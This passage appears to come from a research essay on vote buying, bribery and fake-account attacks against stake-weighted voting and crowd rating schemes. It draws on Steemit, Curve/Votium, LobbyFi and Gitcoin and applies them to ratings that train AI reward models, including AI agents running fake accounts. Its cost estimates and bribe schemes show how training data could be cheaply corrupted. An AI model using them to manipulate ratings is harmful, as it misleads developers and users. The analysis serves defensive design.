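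Other events add to the uncertainty. *The Steem News @ 24 August 2019* (2019) reports that two prominent witnesses urged bid-bot owners to accept posts more selectively three days before the update. *HF21 looks likely to pass through* reports that the period in which early voters lost part of their reward shrank from 15 minutes to 5. *The Steem News @ 27 August 2019* (2019) reports that a bug disrupted the network for part of the afternoon of the update, but this was probably too brief to affect the results much. The evidence that the whole package reduced vote selling is therefore much stronger than the evidence that downvotes did.

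The explanation for the decline in human activity has the same problem. Li and colleagues suggest that negative feedback made people hesitate to write and interact, but many people may have stopped writing simply because the update cut their pay. *Steem Hardfork 21* (2019), a user's guide to the update, explains that the update paid for the development fund by shrinking the pool for content. The pool's share of all newly created STEEM fell from 75% to 65%. For every 100 STEEM that had previously gone to posts, authors would now get about 43 instead of 75, a cut of about 42%, and small posts lost even more because of the new curve.

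The bots' decline could also have reduced human activity. *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform* (Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more active on Steemit when bots were more active, though the link weakened as a post gained votes. It also found that changes in rewards affected both people and bots. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2021) argues that bots that automatically publish posts discourage human authors. Both can be true, because a bot that votes for someone's post may encourage its author, while a bot that publishes large numbers of posts takes rewards away from human authors.

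### Downvotes as a weapon

Downvotes can also protect people who buy votes. If a user with little stake downvotes a large holder's bought post, the large holder can retaliate with downvotes that wipe out all of that user's rewards. The small user has much more to lose, so they may leave the post alone. Mosteiro adds that users could pay a bid bot to downvote someone else, so a buyer could suppress a rival's post as well as promote their own.

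*Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined downvotes on Steemit from April 2016 to March 2020. On average, about 9% were between users who had downvoted each other, which suggests that most downvoting was not retaliation. But two users may downvote each other because each dislikes the other's posts, and the figure leaves out people who didn't downvote because they feared retaliation.

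A few users did most of the policing. Only 3.55% of downvoters cast more than 100 downvotes, and about 14% of these active users had bot-like names, such as a word followed by a number. Names are weak evidence, and some of these accounts may have been moderation bots, which removed rewards from spam using voting power that users lent them without payment.

Sun and colleagues list Hive, a blogging site whose blockchain split off from Steem's, among the platforms that share many of Steemit's features, but their data cover only Steemit. Like anyone who lets raters vote against each other's content, Hive's designers had to decide how much a rater must give up to downvote. If it is a lot, few people will use downvotes against bought votes, but if it is only a little, large holders can use them to punish critics.

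## What it costs to buy votes where voting power is traded

Steemit's bots sold votes without selling the tokens behind them, and crypto investors have since built larger markets that do the same. Prices in these markets suggest that a stake protects a vote much less than its size implies. If raters have staked $1 million, a buyer may need only a few hundred dollars to get a single result, because the sellers keep their tokens.

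### Why a vote costs less than its stake

A holder who thinks only about money will sell a vote for anything more than

lost rewards + (chance of deciding the result × loss if the buyer wins)

Holders with a conscience or a reputation to protect will ask for more.

Suppose 10,000 people hold equal stakes, and a win for answer B would reduce the total value of their tokens by $1 million, or $100 each. If each holder has a 1-in-1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, selling their vote costs them 10 cents on average. If they also have no rewards to lose, a buyer could get a majority of 5,001 votes for about $500. But if one person held 51% of the tokens, their vote would decide the result, and they would want at least $510,000 to cover their loss.

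*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) makes a similar argument about miners, who earn money by maintaining a blockchain's records. A small miner bears little of the damage from a successful attack, so an attacker can bribe a majority of small miners cheaply. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) emphasises an opposite effect: when every holder is small, a briber has to corrupt more of them. Both can be true, because spreading the stake among more holders makes each vote cheaper but means the briber has to make more deals. A vote market makes those deals easy, since the buyer can pay one service for thousands of people's votes.

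Sellers also accept a lower price if they think the buyer will win anyway. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* explains that bribing more voters than necessary makes each one less likely to be decisive, and so willing to sell for less. The union leader Jimmy Hoffa apparently used this idea when he tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

No single vote decides the outcome when ratings train a reward model, because each one moves the fitted scores a little. But a seller with a small stake bears only a tiny part of any harm, so the price of a vote stays low.

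### Buying, borrowing, renting and paying by result

A buyer can get voting power in four ways:

| | Who owns the tokens during the vote | What it costs the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tokens | The buyer | Trading costs and any fall in the price |
| Borrowing tokens | The buyer, until they return them | Interest, with other assets tied up as security |
| Renting votes | The seller | A fee |
| Paying by result | The seller | An amount that depends on how everyone votes |

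Large purchases push up a token's price, especially if few people trade it. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study of organisations whose token holders vote on how to run them (DAOs), finds that this price rise can protect small holders. Someone who owns many tokens also loses money if a bad decision lowers their value.

A borrower avoids most of that loss. At 10% interest a year, borrowing $1 million worth of tokens for a week costs about $1,900. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, quoted in FXStreet's *Vitalik thinks token based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021), warned that such a borrower has "governance power without economic interest". In April 2022, someone borrowed a controlling stake in the crypto project Beanstalk and voted to send themselves $182 million from its treasury, as Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan recount in *Emergent Outcomes of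 the veToken Model* (2023).

Votes attached to ordinary shares can also be bought. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, by Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, found an active market for votes among people who lend and borrow US shares, where the average price of a vote was zero.

Requiring voters to lock their tokens makes borrowing tokens impractical, because a borrower can't return them while they are locked. It does not prevent renting voting power, because the tokens can stay with their owner.

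### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe that Andrew Miller devised for votes in which people earn a reward for matching the majority. P is the reward and epsilon is a small extra amount. Suppose a platform pays each of 100 raters $1 for matching the majority. A buyer promises $1.10 to everyone who votes for B if A wins, and nothing if B wins. Each rater then faces these payments:

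| | Vote for A | Vote for B, without the promise | Vote for B, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| B wins | $0 | $1 | $1 |

With the promise, voting for B pays more whichever answer the others choose, except for a rater whose own vote decides the result, who earns $1 either way. If everyone reasons like this, B wins and the buyer owes nothing. The bribe can work even if every rater expects it to fail, because the buyer has promised to pay those who voted for B if B loses.

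The buyer still needs some money in reserve. If A won by 51 to 49, the buyer would owe 49 × $1.10 = $53.90.

For the bribe to work, most raters must care more about money than about answering honestly, and they must believe that the buyer will pay. The buyer could put the money into a contract that pays out automatically, but the contract must be able to check how each rater voted. A rival could also spoil the plan by making a similar promise to raters who vote for A.

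Deposits make the bribe harder to finance. If each rater in the minority loses a $20 deposit as well as the $1 reward, the buyer has to promise more than $21 per rater and needs over $1,000 in reserve. But a successful bribe would still cost the buyer nothing, so deposits only keep out buyers who can't show they have the money.

The raters could also try to exploit the buyer. If they agreed that 55 would vote for A and 45 for B, A would win and the 45 would collect $1.10 each. But each of the 55 could earn ten cents more by switching to B. If six of them switched, B would win and the buyer would owe nothing.

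Buterin argues that the same kind of bribe should work against proof of work, the system that secures Bitcoin, but admits that proof of work has survived. He suggests there may be enough altruism to make attackers doubt they would succeed. The same may be true of raters, but a designer would then be relying on their honesty rather than on the payment rule.

A similar bribe can work even when voters earn nothing for agreeing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of a developer who wants three neighbours to vote to sell their shared green space. The sale would cost each neighbour $1,000. The developer offers each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $1,000 if their vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour is then one cent better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays three cents. If one neighbour decided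 alone, the developer would have to pay at least $1,000.

Dal Bó finds that this works for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. It stops being free if voters mind casting a dishonest vote regardless of the result, if they can make binding agreements with each other, or if the buyer can't tell which votes were decisive. A second buyer can also drive up the price. For ratings, the most useful protection may be raters' pride in honest work. If misreporting bothers each rater as much as losing 50 cents would, the buyer has to pay each of them at least 50 cents.

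### Curve, Convex and Votium

The best evidence on what votes cost comes from Curve, the crypto exchange whose vote-escrow rule Reppo adapted. Curve gives newly created CRV tokens to people who deposit money in its trading pools, and holders who lock their CRV vote each week on how to divide the new tokens among the pools. A company whose token trades in one of the pools wants that pool to win votes, because the extra CRV attracts deposits.

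Other businesses have built a market for these votes. Convex locks CRV for its users, and in March 2023 it held 45% of all locked CRV. People who lock Convex's token, CVX, vote every two weeks on how Convex should use its votes. Votium collects payments from companies and passes them on to CVX holders who vote for the pools those companies want to promote.

Lloyd and colleagues counted $248 million in payments through Votium between September 2021 and March 2023. The correlation between each pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes was 0.88 in the first eight votes and 0.99 after that. In the later period, pools got at least 80% of the vote share that their payments would predict in all but one of the 691 results.

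This is what one would expect from voters who look for the highest payment. Suppose one company offers $60,000 and another $40,000, and each sum is shared equally among the votes for that company's pool. If 10 million votes split evenly, a vote for the first pool earns 1.2 cents and a vote for the second earns 0.8 cents. Voters then switch to the first pool until the pools have 6 million and 4 million votes and every vote earns one cent. Each pool's share of the votes now equals its share of the payments, whatever the voters think of the pools.

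Lloyd and colleagues caution that the correlation does not prove that the payments changed the votes. Some holders had money in the pools they supported and might have voted for them anyway. But Votium offers to vote on a holder's behalf for whichever options pay best, and payments clearly influence those votes.

Frax, which issues a stablecoin (a token meant to keep a steady value), got votes in three ways. By February 2023, Lloyd and colleagues estimate, it had spent:

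| | Amount spent | Votes | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking CRV | $0.62 million | 17.3 million | 5.1 cents |
| Locking CVX | $64.7 million | 2.88 billion | 2.2 cents |
| Paying voters through Votium | $103.7 million | 6.72 billion | 1.5 cents |

The totals for CRV work out to 3.6 cents per vote rather than 5.1, but CRV was still the most expensive option. The comparison also makes locking look worse than it was, because Frax kept the tokens and could use them in later votes. If Frax recovered more than about 31% of what it paid for its CVX, locking CVX was cheaper than paying voters.

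These payments flourished even though locked CRV had an average of 3.5 years left on its lock. Holders can still sell their votes while their tokens are locked, and those who can't sell their tokens for years may especially welcome income from them. Convex also weakened the link between locking and voting. It lets users lock CRV for the full four years, which raises the average, but the people who control its votes lock CVX for only 16 weeks. Companies that pay through Votium don't have to lock anything.

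Locks may still be useful for other reasons. In a sample of 570 DAOs, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* found that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week at those that gave more votes or higher returns for locking. The locks may not have caused the growth, since better-run projects may be more likely to adopt them. Deposit growth is also weak evidence of whether holders sold their votes.

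### Advertising or corruption?

It may be unfair to call the payments on Curve bribes. Curve's votes divide up a subsidy, and voters can direct it wherever they like, including to themselves. A company that pays for votes is promoting its pool, much as it might with an advertisement, and the money goes to people who have locked up their tokens. In *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread about vote buying, one participant defends renting out any token vote but recognises that directing new tokens differs from voting on how to run an organisation.

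The comparison with advertising fits only part of what a rating scheme does. Reppo's votes also direct new tokens to publishers, so a publisher who buys votes is partly buying a larger share of a subsidy, but the same votes become training data. On Curve, nobody has to believe that the pool with the most votes is the best one, whereas training a reward model on votes assumes that a vote for an answer is evidence that people prefer it. A platform could keep votes bought for rewards out of the training data by using one vote to divide the rewards and a separate set of ratings to train models.

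Votium also depends on public voting records, which let it pay people according to how they voted (*Stablecoins*, 2025). A similar market for ratings would be much harder to run if buyers couldn't see each rater's ratings.

### The LobbyFi purchase

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, and holders of its ARB token vote on how to run it. They can delegate their votes to LobbyFi, which sells the votes and pays the holders an income. Holding ARB otherwise pays nothing, so many holders have little reason to refuse.

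In an Arbitrum DAO election that ended on 3 April 2025, a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the price was roughly 0.15% of their value.

Twelve candidates competed for three seats on an oversight committee. The bought votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he had not asked for them. He came fourth with 26.3 million votes, well behind the third-placed candidate's 40.7 million, according to the final count published in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*. Without the bought votes he would have had about 7 million and come sixth. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) incorrectly reported that the purchase helped him win a seat.

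The purchase failed because LobbyFi had too few votes to sell, not because they were too expensive. Schiarizzi needed about 14.4 million more votes, which would have cost 3.7 ETH at the same price and brought the total to 8.7 ETH. LobbyFi estimated in *OpCo*, a note explaining its price, that a seat was worth about 66 ETH in pay and bonuses.

LobbyFi sets its own prices. When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, it generally charges 1% of the expected financial gain, according to Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. Otherwise it tries to charge less than it would cost to borrow the tokens. For the committee seat, 1% would have been about 0.66 ETH, but LobbyFi charged 5 ETH for an immediate purchase and offered an auction that someone could win with as little as 0.5 ETH.

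CryptoSlate also describes a sale of 20.1 million votes for 0.0652 ETH, or less than $150. The price per vote was about one eightieth of the price in the committee election. The value of a stake is therefore a poor guide to the price of its votes, which also depends on what the buyer can gain and whether the seller has any other use for them.

### How Arbitrum responded

In July 2025, Arbitrum's voters abolished a rule that had stopped candidates in the committee election from casting more than 33% of their own votes for themselves. The proposal, Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*, argues that candidates could get around the rule by buying votes through a new account, which put those who obeyed it at a disadvantage. Voters did not ban vote buying. *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)* records that in the committee's next election, in June 2026, one candidate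 openly explained casting half of his votes for himself.

Entropy also opposed removing bought votes from the count, because this would encourage sellers to operate in secret. Another participant in *DAO Discussion* suggested limiting how many votes one voter could give a candidate. That would have forced LobbyFi to split its votes among several candidates, but a seller could probably avoid the limit by using several accounts.

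The latest documented LobbyFi sale on Arbitrum was in autumn 2025, when the security firm blockful bought votes as a test. It is unclear whether LobbyFi still sells votes in late 2026. Votium was still active in September 2025, according to *Voting-Bloc Entropy*.

### The case for vote markets

Many of Arbitrum's voters preferred an open market to a hidden one. In *DAO Discussion*, one group points out that LobbyFi's openness let them see who had bought votes and for whom. Others argue that holders have a right to use their tokens as they wish, and that higher turnout would make bought votes matter less. LobbyFi says it wants to make voting more engaging, and describes Arbitrum as already a "7-party plutocracy".

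Selling votes might improve some company decisions. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that shareholders trade votes because some know more than others, so trading could move votes from shareholders who know little to better-informed ones.

That argument works when the buyer and seller want the same thing, such as a more valuable company. It fails when a software firm buys ratings for its own product, because the firm wants favourable ratings whether or not the product is good. Higher turnout also helps only if the extra raters give their own opinions, and bought ratings raise turnout without adding any.

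Openness could be more useful for ratings than for elections, because a developer who knows which ratings were bought can leave them out of the training data. But buyers who want to influence the model would then have a strong reason to avoid the open market, so the developer would still need other ways to find them.

### The price of changing a 60-to-40 result

Suppose A leads B by 60% to 40% in a stake-weighted round, and the tokens behind the votes are worth $1 million. A buyer has to add just over $200,000 worth of stake to B's side or get holders with just over $100,000 worth to switch from A. The market prices above give a rough idea of the cost:

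| | Stake needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tokens | $200,000 | $200,000, some of which the buyer can recover later |
| Borrowing tokens for a week at 10% a year | $200,000 | $385 |
| Renting idle votes at LobbyFi's 0.15% | $200,000 | $300 |
| Paying A's backers to switch at Frax's rate | $100,000 | $1,700 |

Frax's rate is the least certain of these because the price of CRV changed a lot over the period. Frax spent an average of 89 cents on each CRV it locked, so a payment of 1.5 cents per vote was about 1.7% of that.

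If the winning answer's author receives $500, as in the earlier example, renting idle votes would be profitable, but paying A's backers at Frax's rate would not. Someone with $300 might therefore be able to buy the result in a scheme that advertises $1 million in stakes.

Flipping the equally weighted pool of 100 raters cost only $55 in the earlier example. If the platform pays raters $1 for matching the majority, a buyer using a P + epsilon promise might pay nothing. Equal weights therefore don't make ratings expensive to buy, but the buyer has to deal with many raters, whereas one transaction is enough where a service rents out votes.

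That transaction still depends on how many votes are available to rent. LobbyFi's supply was about 9% of the votes in the Arbitrum election, and it would have needed about twice as many to overturn a 60-to-40 lead. A much smaller share could decide the result on a platform like Reppo, where holders can move all their voting power into one small round. If holders with 1% of the platform's stake are rating a pair of answers, someone who rents another 1% can decide the result unless all of them vote the other way.

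## Stopping one person from voting as many

A buyer who can't pay enough real voters may be able to create fake ones instead. If every vote counts equally, the platform has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Weighting votes by stake avoids this problem, because splitting a stake across accounts gains nothing, but it lets anyone with enough money buy influence openly. Some designers compromise, usually by counting large stakes at less than their full size, but this works only if the platform can also tell people apart.

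### Why only proportional weights are safe

Write f(x) for the weight of an account with a stake of x tokens. Splitting a + b tokens between two accounts never pays if

f(a + b) ≥ f(a) + f(b)

Two holders can also merge their stakes in one account. That never pays if

f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b)

If both conditions hold for all stakes, the two sides must be equal. Two tokens then count twice as much as one, three count three times as much, and so on, which is proportional weighting.

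Equal votes fail the first condition, because one person with two accounts gets two votes. Weights based on the square of the stake fail the second. Two people with 100 tokens each would have a weight of 10,000 each, or 20,000 together, but a joint account would have 40,000. Holders would have a reason to hand their tokens to one manager.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, prove a similar result about dividing a fixed reward among Bitcoin miners. Shares proportional to contributions are the only ones that pay out the whole reward, treat all accounts alike and give nobody a reason to split or merge accounts. This holds even when the rule can make one account's share depend on everyone else's contributions.

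### Square roots, caps and quadratic voting

Suppose an account's weight is the square root of its stake. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account has a weight of 100. If they split the tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account has 100 tokens and a weight of 10, for a total weight of 1,000.

Fees for opening accounts limit this, but less than one might hope. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, calculate the best strategy when each account costs c tokens in fees. Under the square-root rule, the holder should put c tokens in each account, which gives a total weight of

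budget ÷ (2√c)

With a fee of 4 tokens per account, a budget of 10,000 tokens pays for 1,250 accounts that hold 4 tokens each, with a total weight of 2,500. Raising the fee to 16 tokens cuts the total weight to 1,250. But at any fee, doubling the budget doubles the weight, so large holders who split their stakes regain voting power proportional to their holdings. The square-root rule limits only people who keep their tokens in one account.

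Bennett and colleagues applied this to the ten latest votes at each of five crypto organisations. At Uniswap, a crypto exchange, matching the combined weight of everyone who voted would cost an average of $302.6 million with proportional weights, but only $74,900 with square-root weights if the attacker split the money across many accounts. The same $74,900 in a single account would provide 0.38% of the weight needed. These figures hold only if existing voters don't split their own stakes. If they all did, the attacker's advantage would mostly disappear, but so would the limit on large holders.

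A cap on stake has the same weakness. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each Bittensor wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for majority control from 1–2% to about 20%, a much larger gain than they got from power or logarithmic weights. But their calculation doesn't account for holders moving tokens into new wallets. If the cap is 500 tokens, a holder with 10,000 can recover their full weight by splitting them across 20 wallets. Even if each wallet cost 5 tokens to open, they would keep a weight of 9,900.

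Because the cap is tied to a percentile of wallets, someone could also open many nearly empty wallets to lower the 88th percentile and reduce the weight of their larger rivals.

Quadratic voting uses square roots for a different purpose, to let people show how much they care. Each voter has a budget of credits, and casting V votes on one question takes V² credits. If every rater got 100 points a week, as suggested earlier, a rater could cast ten votes on one comparison or one vote on each of 100 comparisons. Each additional vote on a comparison takes more credits than the last, so it makes sense to cast many only where the result matters a lot.

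The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl showed that quadratic voting can work very well, but as Bennett and colleagues point out, their proof assumes that each voter has a single verified identity. Someone with 100 credits can buy ten votes on a question from one account, or 100 votes by spreading the credits over 100 accounts. If the platform gives every account 100 free credits, each fake account also adds another 100.

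### Counting rules that ignore extra votes

A platform could instead try to count votes so that extra accounts are useless. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) studies rules under which nobody gains by repeating their own vote and nobody loses by voting at all. Under the first requirement a copy of someone's vote can't help them, and under the second it can't hurt them, so copies can't change the result. A 60-to-40 vote must then have the same result as a 1-to-1 vote, which is a tie that a rule treating both answers alike can break only by chance.

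Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* studies rules that can use chance and under which no one gains by voting more than once. With two answers, the most useful of these rules picks an answer if everyone prefers it and otherwise flips a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1.

The outlook is better if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let c be the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Unless the vote is unanimous, in which case the favourite always wins, their best rule picks the leading answer with probability

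½ + c × (lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most c, which is no more than it costs.

Suppose winning is worth $500 to a rater and an extra account costs $1, so c is 0.002. If 100 raters split 60 to 40, A wins only 54% of the time, and an account would have to cost $12.50 to make A certain to win. At $1 an account, A is certain to win with a lead of 250 votes, so the rule works well for 10,000 raters who split in the same proportion.

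This protection fails if supporters share the cost of fake accounts. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule against such groups. Even when each account costs $12.50 and every rater values a win at $500, that rule picks A only about 51% of the time. A larger pool of raters doesn't help, because it also contains more supporters to share the cost.

Another approach is to keep a default result unless a large majority votes for an alternative, A. If 20% of the votes are fake and all of them back A, A can reach 60% with the support of only half of the genuine raters. Requiring more than 60% therefore ensures that A wins only if most genuine raters prefer it. When a third of the votes are fake, the threshold rises to more than two thirds, which the genuine raters can't reach on their own because they cast only two thirds of the votes. This is why *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports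 that such rules can work with up to one-third fake voters.

Fake voters can still block a change. In one example from *Safe Voting* (2020), a change needs more than 90% of the votes, so it would take 19 genuine voters to overcome two fake ones. For ratings, the developer could by default leave a pair of answers out of the training data unless one of them passes the threshold. The developer would then lose many close comparisons, and a company could use fake accounts to remove comparisons its rival had won.

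### What another account should cost

With ordinary majority voting, accounts must cost enough to make faking a majority unprofitable. Reversing a 60-to-40 result among 100 raters takes 21 new accounts, so if the winner gets $500, each account must cost at least $24. Among 10,000 raters with the same split, it takes 2,001 accounts, so 25 cents each is enough. However, a buyer who can reuse the accounts in 100 rounds can spread their cost over 100 prizes, which reduces a $24 price to 24 cents per round.

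Returnable deposits add much less than fees to the cost of running extra accounts. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* considers requiring each account to deposit 1 ETH, and points out that this would exclude people who don't have that much and that others could borrow it. At 10% interest a year, borrowing a $100 deposit for a week costs 19 cents. The platform also can't charge people more for their second and third accounts, because it doesn't know which accounts those are.

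Proof-of-personhood methods try to limit each person to one account. A platform can ask for a government document or, like Worldcoin, scan people's irises. BrightID uses a social graph to check who has vouched for whom. Idena makes everyone solve puzzles at the same time, so that one person can't easily solve them for several accounts. All of these methods exclude people who can't or won't take part, and some require sensitive personal data.

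Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, complains that there is no public figure for what it costs to get past any of them, because companies learn this privately from attacks. He proposes an experiment to find out:

1. A platform sets up a fund that pays anyone who permanently gives up their verified account.
2. It starts with a low offer and raises it slowly.
3. When a sudden wave of accounts accepts, the platform records the offer as the price of forging an identity.

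If almost nobody will sell an account for $5 but hundreds will for $6, a platform shouldn't let an account earn or influence more than about $6. This price depends on the size of the fund used to buy accounts, since a bigger fund makes it worth investing more in forgery. It also reflects real people's willingness to sell their accounts, which is useful for a rating scheme because a buyer can use both real and forged accounts. This is still a proposal, and no prices have been measured.

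### Gitcoin's grant rounds

The most detailed public figures on fake accounts come from Gitcoin, which runs rounds of funding for software and other public projects. Donors give money, and Gitcoin adds more from a matching fund using a relative of quadratic voting:

project's total = (sum of the square roots of its donations)²

One donation of $100 gives a total of $100, while 100 donations of $1 give $10,000. Gitcoin then scales the matching money to fit the fund. A project's owner could therefore gain a lot by splitting one donation among many accounts.

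After each round, Gitcoin looked for fake donors and removed their influence on the matching. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* gives the results for five rounds in 2021 and 2022:

| Round | Donors flagged as fake | Share of all donations | Share of money donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.1% | 6.6% | no figure |
| 12 | 29.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| 13 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 14 | 35.9% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
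| 15 | 23.1% | 33.5% | 17.2% |

These figures count the accounts that Gitcoin flagged, some of which may have been honest. In round 14, its process flagged about 1.6 times as many accounts as human reviewers would have. The figures also leave out any undetected fakes.

According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, a very large portion of the fake donors in round 14 were "airdrop farming". They were building up activity on many accounts in the hope that some project would later give free tokens to active users, not trying to steer the grants. A rating platform with its own token would probably attract the same people. They might not care which answer wins, but their careless ratings would still end up in the training data.

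To stop fake accounts before they donated, Gitcoin created Passport, which gave users a trust score for collecting "stamps", such as a verified Twitter or GitHub account. It didn't work well at first. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reports that 58% of the accounts removed in round 15 had a Passport. If all 20,055 Passport users donated, about 27% of them were flagged, compared with 20% of the other donors. Passport may have attracted fake accounts because a high score increased the matching money.

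The stamps were also easy to get. Almost all Passports had a Twitter account, but fewer than half of these accounts had more than ten tweets, and Gitcoin noted that people can buy such accounts in bulk. Staking Gitcoin's token was a much better sign of honesty. But Gitcoin warned that this might not last, because early stakers were probably trustworthy anyway and attackers could buy the token once they knew that staking it raised their scores.

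Gitcoin later relied more on patterns of behaviour. Gitcoin's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* says that donation data alone can never stop all fake accounts. It describes combining a model that assesses accounts by their past transactions with a method that gives less matching money to projects whose donors form a tightly connected group. Round 23 used both, according to human.tech's *Human Passport x Gitcoin Grants*.

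A rating platform could similarly give less weight to accounts that almost always agree with each other. This would reduce the influence of a crude set of fake accounts. But it would also penalise honest raters who share unusual needs, such as the screen-reader users in the earlier example, and a careful attacker could evade it by making the fake accounts disagree on comparisons that don't matter.

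### Token giveaways

Crypto projects that give away tokens face a similar problem because they usually pay per account. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) reports that researchers found fake accounts that the exchange ParaSwap had missed when it screened participants in its giveaway.

Identity checks don't fully stop one person from voting as many. In 2022, the exchange Binance issued a token that only users who had passed its identity check could receive. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) studied a giveaway linked to this token and counted an address as fake only if its owner did not appeal or lost the appeal. It found 23,240 fakes among 193,701 addresses, or 12%. The addresses had been filtered first, so the rate for the whole giveaway may differ, but identity checks clearly hadn't limited everyone to one address.

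### What AI agents have changed

Some defences depend on the time it takes a person to open and maintain an account. Wagman and Conitzer's 2008 example was solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. As of 2026, AI agents can solve many of these puzzles, fill in registration forms and run accounts for months. They can also write the tweets that would have made Gitcoin's fake donors more convincing. An extra account may now cost a few cents instead of an hour of someone's time.

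Passport has changed its scores in response to fake accounts that are getting better at imitating people. Its January update, *Stamp re-weight* (2026), raised a biometric check from 5 points to 6 and an identity and sanctions check from 1 to 3. It also added a stamp for a history of playing video games on Steam, which Passport considers hard to fake on a large scale, and retired the stamps for BrightID and Idena because few people used them and verification kept failing. Passport's usual target is 20 points, so neither the biometric check nor the identity check is enough on its own.

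An AI agent can't easily give someone a second face or passport, though AI-generated images may help to fool checks made through a camera. But a verified person can let an agent do all their rating. The developer would then pay for a human preference and get an AI model's opinion, as can also happen in paid surveys.

### Real people who sell access

Identity checks don't stop real people from renting out their accounts, like the eleven raters in the earlier example who hand over their logins. Porobov recounts how an operator paid people who had passed Idena's puzzle test for the use of their accounts. Each account belonged to a different person, as the test was meant to ensure, but one operator controlled them all.

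The platform could require a new face scan before every session. A buyer would then need each seller to be present, which would make the arrangement slower and more expensive. But the seller could still pass the scan and then choose whatever answer the buyer wants.

Choosing raters at random and changing them often also makes bribery harder to organise. In *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*, a forum thread about inspectors who check charity projects, one participant argues that this isn't enough when the prize is large. Taking the median of several reports removes the effect of one dishonest inspector, but not of a bribed majority. The participant suggests that inspectors pay a deposit and lose it if someone later proves them wrong. That could work when an inspector approves a charity that turns out not to exist, but nobody can prove that a rater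 lied about which of two AI responses they preferred.

When verified accounts are for sale, giving each account one vote also begins to work like stake weighting, because people with more money can get more votes. At $20 per account, someone with $20,000 can buy 1,000 votes. Gitcoin warns that raising the price of false identities can mean that only the rich can buy them. A high price still protects the platform if it exceeds what a buyer can gain, but the platform has little control over what real people charge. Someone who earns $2 a week from rating might rent out their account for $5, however much the platform spent verifying their identity.

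## Making a bought rating hard to prove and deliver

A buyer has to find people who are willing to sell, reach the right raters, know which items they will see, check how they rated them, and make them a promise they believe. Steemit's bots and Votium had little trouble with this because public records showed who held voting power and how they had used it. A rating platform can hide much of that information, but hiding it also makes the ratings harder for outsiders to check.

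### Drawing raters at random

On Reppo, voters choose what to vote on, so a buyer can direct all the voters they have bribed to one submission. A platform can prevent this by assigning items at random. Suppose it has 1,000 raters and shows each pair of answers to five of them. If raters could pick their own pairs, a buyer would need to bribe only three raters to decide which answer wins. With random assignment, the buyer has to bribe a large share of the pool and hope that enough of those raters are assigned to that pair.

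The table shows how often B wins a majority if the pool is large:

| | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest raters all prefer A, and the buyer has 10% of the pool | 0.86% | 0.0034% |
| Honest raters split 60 to 40 for A, and there is no buyer | 32% | 21% |
| Honest raters split 60 to 40 for A, and the buyer has 10% of the pool | 43% | 38% |

When honest raters agree, the buyer wins about one in 30,000 panels of 15. But on a close pair, the buyer raises B's chance of winning by 16 percentage points on panels of 15, compared with 11 on panels of five. The buyer has already moved the pool's support for B from 40% to 46%, and a larger panel measures that support more precisely.

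If the developer trains on individual ratings instead of majorities, a buyer with 10% of the raters still supplies about 10% of the ratings. Random assignment only stops the buyer from concentrating those ratings on the pairs that matter most. Random assignment also does little against a very large holder if the platform draws panel seats in proportion to stake. Someone with 60% of the stake would win 68% of five-seat panels and 79% of 15-seat panels, even if everyone else voted the other way.

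A buyer can get around random assignment with an open offer, such as $5 for anyone who is assigned a given pair of answers and can prove they chose B. A majority on a five-person panel then costs $15 to $25, however large the pool is. Whoever writes an answer can also make it easy to recognise by including an unusual phrase. The platform could reword the answers, but that might change which one is better.

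Short deadlines leave less time to arrange a deal. In *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*, one participant suggests offering charity inspections as $15 tasks to nearby gig workers, so the charity can't predict whom to bribe. The charity could still offer a bribe when the worker arrives.

### Taking away the receipt

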